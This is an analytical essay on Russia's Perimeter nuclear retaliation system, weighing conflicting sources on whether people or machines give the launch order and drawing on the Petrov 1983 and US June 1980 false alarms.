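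The documents also revealed more than Russia needed to disclose to signal that it had a strong bunker. They included the distance between the exits and the design of the ventilation, both of which could help someone planning an attack. It also would not make sense to ban drivers' phones while deliberately publishing such details. The heaps of rock are weak evidence that Russia meant to send a signal, since they are very hard to avoid when hollowing out a mountain.

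The ministry probably bought ordinary building materials through its usual public system without expecting anyone to collect and connect thousands of orders. Russia has clearer ways to send a warning. When Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in a message to Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, Trump responded by repositioning two nuclear submarines. No comparable response to the tenders is known. Officials may have been content for foreign intelligence services to notice the construction, even if they did not publish the tenders for that purpose.

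## How much human judgement does the system retain?

No witness with direct knowledge of Perimeter has claimed that it can launch anything before someone switches it on. The witnesses disagree about what happens next. Some said that a person at a reserve command post must still give the launch order, while others said that instruments can give it.

### Eleven accounts and five decision points

In this table, "either" means that a source describes both arrangements or uses words that fit both.

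| Source | Assessing the warning | Preliminary command | Judging the conditions | Launch order | Keys at the launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Not said | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Not said | Not said | Machine | Person | Machine |
| Katayev, 1993 | Not said | Person | Either | Either | Not said |
| Surikov, 1993 (rejected design) | Not said | Not said | Machine | Machine | Not said |
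| Blair, 1993 | Not said | Person | Machine | Either | Machine |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Person | Person | Machine | Person | Not said |
| Timoshenko, about 2008 to 2012 | Not said | Not said | Machine | Machine | Not said |
| Karakayev, 2011 | Not said | Not said | Not said | Not said | Not said |
| Khalin, 2022 and 2026 | Not said | Not said | Not said | Either | Not said |
| Podvig, 2025 and 2026 | Either | Person | Either | Either | Machine |
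| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, retold by Есина in 2026 | Not said | Either | Machine | Machine | Not said |

Some entries in the table are judgement calls. Danilevich gave two answers that are not quite consistent, and "person" is the more natural reading. In Blair's account, the equipment forms the launch order by itself, but a small team has to carry out mechanical steps. The "machine" entry for Podvig in the last column applies to missiles in silos.

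In seven of the eleven accounts, instruments establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and contact has been lost. The accounts disagree mainly about what gives the launch order. Four say a machine does, two say a person does, and another four allow either. Only Rossiyskaya Gazeta says the system can enable itself. Hardly any of the accounts describe how officers assess the original warning, the stage at which Podvig thinks automation is most dangerous.

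Korobushin and Surikov had the closest access to the trigger in the 1980s, but they contradict each other about whether it entered service. Surikov is more believable because he was admitting a failure, while Korobushin had a reason to make retaliation sound certain. Danilevich knew the General Staff's rules better than its equipment, which makes him more useful on the question of who gives orders. Katayev knew what industry had delivered but not how the armed forces used it. Yarynich knew the design from the inside, but he wanted to reassure Americans about accidents, the opposite of Korobushin's motive.

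The knowledge of all these men dates mainly from the Soviet period. Khalin is the only named insider to have described equipment from after 2005, and he was writing about a project he had worked on. Karakayev had the best access of anyone in 2011 but revealed nothing about who decides. Timoshenko's known career was with warheads. Rossiyskaya Gazeta named no witness for its version.

Blair and Podvig are outsiders. Blair relied on unnamed informants and was campaigning for both countries to take missiles off alert. Podvig has no obvious interest in making Perimeter sound frightening or safe, but his reconstruction depends heavily on Yarynich's book, his own interview with Khromov and a few Soviet documents.

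### A crew always takes the last step

Yarynich and David Hoffman support this reading, though Hoffman may have got it from Yarynich. Danilevich probably supports it too. Podvig came close to it in 2025, when he wrote that the command system had never operated in automatic mode. He concluded that someone in the chain of command would have to assess the whole situation before ordering a launch, even after losing contact with the leadership. He also reported that the system's designers studied how many people should take part in the decision.

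Podvig's claim that the system was never in automatic mode relies on a Soviet document from 1985, which cannot show what the armed forces did later. In 2026 he wrote, more cautiously, only that the system was not in automatic mode "back then". His point that the crew would assess the whole situation is also an inference. Nobody who served at a reserve post has described making such an assessment, and in the same 2025 paper he calls the crew's autonomy unknown.

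Korobushin's account contradicts the view that a crew always takes the last step, and so does Katayev's description of sensors that take over once someone has removed a block. In the Soviet Union of the mid-1980s, a crew still most likely took the last step, because Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich all said that the high command had rejected automatic retaliation. No one has shown that a crew always does so in Russia today, and Khalin's description of two modes is a particular reason for doubt.

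### Someone can switch the system to automatic mode

On this reading, people keep the decision to enable the system but can give up the decision to launch. Khalin, Katayev and Korobushin support this reading, and Podvig accepts it as a technical possibility. A reserve post already has sensors and its own authorisation codes, so to automate the launch decision, engineers would only have to connect the sensors to the device that sends the order.

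Surikov's testimony is the main evidence against an automatic mode in the Soviet period. He said that his automatic trigger never got beyond a design, a stronger claim than that the armed forces chose not to use it. If he was right, any automatic mode must date from after Marshal Akhromeev turned the design down, perhaps from the modernisation that Khalin worked on. No evidence has emerged that anyone switched on such a mode outside a test.

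Much would depend on when the leaders switch the system on. They normally send the preliminary command only after the early-warning system has detected a missile attack. Under the proposal Belyakov defended in 1985, they would have activated automatic retaliation in a "threatening period", before any attack. Podvig presumes they would have done this by sending the preliminary command as the crisis began.

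### The machine decides alone

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, RIA Novosti and Timoshenko all described Perimeter as able to decide on its own to strike. The English translation of Karakayev's interview suggests the same, but the translation is doubtful. None of these accounts comes from a witness known to have worked on the decision-making equipment.

There is also a technical objection to the idea that Perimeter could activate itself. No launch order can take effect until the leaders have authorised the preliminary command. According to Podvig, the General Staff can probably raise the readiness of the forces in a crisis before that, but it cannot issue the command on its own. To activate itself, Perimeter would therefore need a power that the designers withheld even from the General Staff.

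Even Korobushin, whose account gives people the smallest role, said that the system was off outside a crisis. It is therefore very unlikely that Perimeter can act with no human permission at all. The idea that it can may have come from descriptions of automatic mode that begin after the leaders have enabled the system and so omit that step.

### What Podvig said in 2006 and in 2026

In April 2006, Podvig discussed Belyakov's memorandum on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He wrote that the Soviet Union had never built the automatic doomsday machine, also known as the Dead Hand, and that Perimeter was "something quite different". When a reader quoted Wikipedia and insisted that Perimeter had an automatic response, Podvig replied that Wikipedia was wrong and that Perimeter "did not and does not have" one.

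Twenty years later, Podvig responded to Khalin's claim about two modes, writing that the system was already capable of operating automatically in the 1980s.

Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the name "Perimeter". In the 2006 exchange, Podvig called it just a communication system that uses rockets to transmit launch orders. Such a system only sends orders, whether a person or a circuit triggers it. He accepted that missiles could leave their silos "or garages" without any action by divisional or regimental crews, but warned against confusing this with an automatic decision to retaliate. In 2026 he was writing about the whole procedure for issuing orders, and the automatic option he described belongs to a reserve command post. His 2006 and 2026 statements can therefore both be true if the command missiles only carry orders and the armed forces never used the automatic option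 at the post.

Podvig's two readings of Belyakov are hard to reconcile. In 2006 he took the memorandum as a proposal for a machine that did not exist. In 2026 he used it as evidence that an existing system was not running in automatic mode. The earlier reading fits better, because Belyakov wrote about creating a system and Surikov said that his own trigger was never realised.

Podvig also gives no source for the capability in the 1980s. He may have deduced it from the rules, since a machine can in principle apply any rule with fixed conditions. But that would show only that automatic operation was feasible, not that anyone had installed the connection it required. Khalin's claim about the present does not depend on whether Podvig is right about the 1980s.

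### A false warning and a dead line

An example makes the practical difference between the readings clearer. Suppose that in the middle of a crisis, Russian satellites falsely report a group of missiles coming from the United States. A few minutes later, a fault cuts a reserve command post off from both the leadership and the General Staff. Everyone is alive, and no nuclear weapon has exploded.

In Podvig's account, the reserve post can launch only under three conditions: permission, lost contact and nuclear explosions. These rules matter only if the leaders have not launched on warning, since they would do that through the ordinary command system.

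In the crewed system, officers at the early-warning centres can report that the alarm is false. If the leaders agree, they send no preliminary command, and the reserve post has no authority even if its communication lines fail. If the leaders believe the alarm and send the command, the post has permission and has lost contact, but its crew must wait because there are no explosions. People could make matters worse here, because an officer who was sure that war had begun might want to act early. It isn't known whether the equipment would stop him.

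**Automatic after a detected attack.** The same people assess the alarm and decide whether to send the preliminary command. If they send it because of a false alarm, the instruments detect no explosions and the system does not launch. Nobody at the post can launch too soon or stop a launch triggered by a faulty sensor.

If the system is **automatic from the start of a crisis**, the leaders will have sent the preliminary command days earlier. Officers may correctly dismiss the satellite warning, but their decision does not affect the post, which already has permission. When the communications line fails, only the absence of explosions prevents a launch.

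No missile leaves its silo in any of these settings as long as the sensors work, because the system requires an explosion before it launches. The rejected Soviet plan with a stop order did not include that requirement, according to its published description, so a false warning followed by a broken line could have started a nuclear war. The procedure Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes, in which launch follows a manual switch-on, has the same flaw.

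### One unexplained explosion

Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes on Russian territory while the line is still down, perhaps from an accident at a storage site or a single missile fired by a third country. The leaders might well decide not to retaliate, as Khromov thought Soviet leaders would have decided after a single explosion, but they could not tell the reserve post so.

| Setting | No explosion | One unexplained explosion | Who could still prevent the launch order |
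|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | No launch | The crew may launch, if the leaders believed the false warning | The crew, or the leaders if they restore contact |
| Automatic after a detected attack | No launch | Launch, if the leaders believed the false warning | The leaders, if they restore contact in time |
| Automatic from the start of a crisis | No launch | Launch, even if everyone dismissed the warning | The leaders, if they restore contact in time |

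A crew in the post can notice that a single explosion does not look like an American attack. They could try another channel or wait to see whether more explosions follow. If the sensors trigger the transmitter directly, neither is possible unless the designers built in a delay.

The sensors might also need to detect more than one explosion. Danilevich and Timoshenko both spoke of a massive strike, and a high threshold would prevent a launch in this example. No account gives a figure for the threshold.

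If the leaders switch on automatic mode only after detecting an attack, the officers who assess the warning can still prevent the disaster. They have only minutes to recognise a false alarm, but if they do, the system will not have permission to act when the later explosion occurs. If the leaders switched it on at the start of the crisis, the missiles will launch even if the officers judge the warning correctly. The leaders could presumably cancel their permission while the line still worked, but Podvig's reconstruction does not include a procedure for this, and a cancellation might not get through after the line failed.

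After the command missiles launch, submarine and bomber crews could still refuse to fire. Podvig's 2006 remark about missiles leaving their garages suggests that the higher-level crews of mobile missiles might not be able to stop a launch.

### Does an operator add anything to a red light?

Podvig is right that an operator who always turns the key when a red light comes on makes no difference to whether the missiles launch.

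An operator who sometimes refuses may not be much better than one who always obeys. A crew that refused one order in ten, more or less at random, would prevent a tenth of mistaken launches, but also a tenth of the retaliation that the system exists to guarantee. People improve the system only if they refuse more often when the light is wrong than when it is right, which requires information that the light does not show.

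A reserve crew would have little such knowledge, because its authority begins when it has lost contact with the people who know most about the crisis. But it would probably know how many explosions the sensors had registered and how far apart they were, and it would remember the political situation before it lost contact. It might also pick up civilian broadcasts. In the example with one explosion, this information could be enough to raise serious doubt.

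The crew could also wait. If the plan is to ride out an attack before retaliating, the state has already accepted the loss of many missiles, and a bunker built to survive a direct hit gives the crew some time. An hour's delay could be very useful if it let the leaders restore contact. The crew would have less time to wait if it had to launch during an attack, because more missiles could be destroyed every minute. The operator's value therefore depends partly on how urgently he is ordered to act, and no Russian source has disclosed that.

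Podvig also claims that automation matters more where officers assess the warning and leaders issue the preliminary command. The examples support this when leaders enable the system only after an alarm. Officers can then keep the reserve post powerless by rejecting a false alarm, and they can still compare satellite data with radar data and telephone one another. Their assessment would matter even more if Russia launched on warning, because a false alarm could then lead directly to a launch without any explosion to confirm an attack. Podvig accepts that Russia is technically capable of launching on warning.

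His argument does not hold if the leaders enable automatic mode at the start of a crisis. Assessing a later warning would then have no effect on the reserve post, where an operator with a key would be the only remaining check. Podvig himself calls Belyakov's proposal not far from the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, though an operator who could refuse would make the two substantially different.

### Petrov's doubt

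Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who rejected the satellite alarm in September 1983, had knowledge of the warning system beyond what his screen showed. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer and the deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time adjusting the software of the satellite system, Oko, which had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at its command centre.

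On the night of the alarm, the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Podvig summarises the reasons Petrov later gave, besides the lack of visual confirmation, for deciding that the alarm was false. A surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, and a real one would involve far more missiles than the computer had reported. The system was also new, and false alarms were known to happen. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had processed a signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

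In a 2022 article on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig argues that Petrov did not literally save the world and notes that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have done so. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between Petrov and any decision. If all of them had believed the alarm, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command, followed by a wait for explosions that would not have come. The popular story instead assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning.

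In 2022 Podvig was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he said only that this was likely. The later claim is safer because, although there is no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act, the record is thin and Petrov's report helped the higher command centres reach the right conclusion. The military also took the incident seriously. According to a semi-official history, it led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

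Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. The satellite system's designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, so it took courage to call a higher command centre and insist that the computer was wrong. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

Some of his reasons would help a crew at a reserve post. They could reason, as he did about five missiles, that nobody is likely to start a nuclear war with a single explosion. His belief that an attack would not come out of the blue would not help them, because the post has authority only if the leaders have already taken an attack seriously. Podvig points out that Soviet officers expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which made it easier to dismiss alarms in calmer times. That expectation would make a false alarm more convincing during a real crisis.

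Petrov's knowledge of the software would also be hard to reproduce. An ordinary duty officer may know that a system sometimes fails without being able to tell when it is failing. Petrov could pass on his doubt as advice for others to check, whereas the crew of an isolated post would have to act alone.

Petrov's case therefore supports both sides. It shows that an officer can reject a machine's conclusion under great pressure. Most of the command centres that received the erroneous alert order in the 1970s did the same. But Petrov did this at the stage Podvig worries about, and he had a separate source of information. If the designers have since removed the visual channel, as Ryabikhin reports, a duty officer today would have less information than Petrov did.

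### When officers followed the display

Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023) reconstructs a case in which American officers had good reason to distrust a display and still acted on it. Early on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The air defence command, NORAD, had detected nothing, but bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

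Duty officers at the command centres then held a conference call. They raised it to a more serious level about nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the error appeared again, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft, although the officers now knew that the system could produce false messages. A 47-cent computer chip had caused the error by inserting stray digits into a routine signal.

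Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people have checklists and tend to follow them. The incident supports him in that officers were slow to abandon a false alarm, but it is weaker evidence that they would launch missiles because of one. Starting bomber engines was a reversible precaution, and the officers never called the top-level conference that would have brought in the president.

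Podvig also applies the case to artificial intelligence. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number, a sceptical officer could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Podvig suspects that AI may differ from older computers only in degree. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more, because officers who expect a surprise attack at any minute will write their checklists for one and judge ambiguous signals with one in mind.
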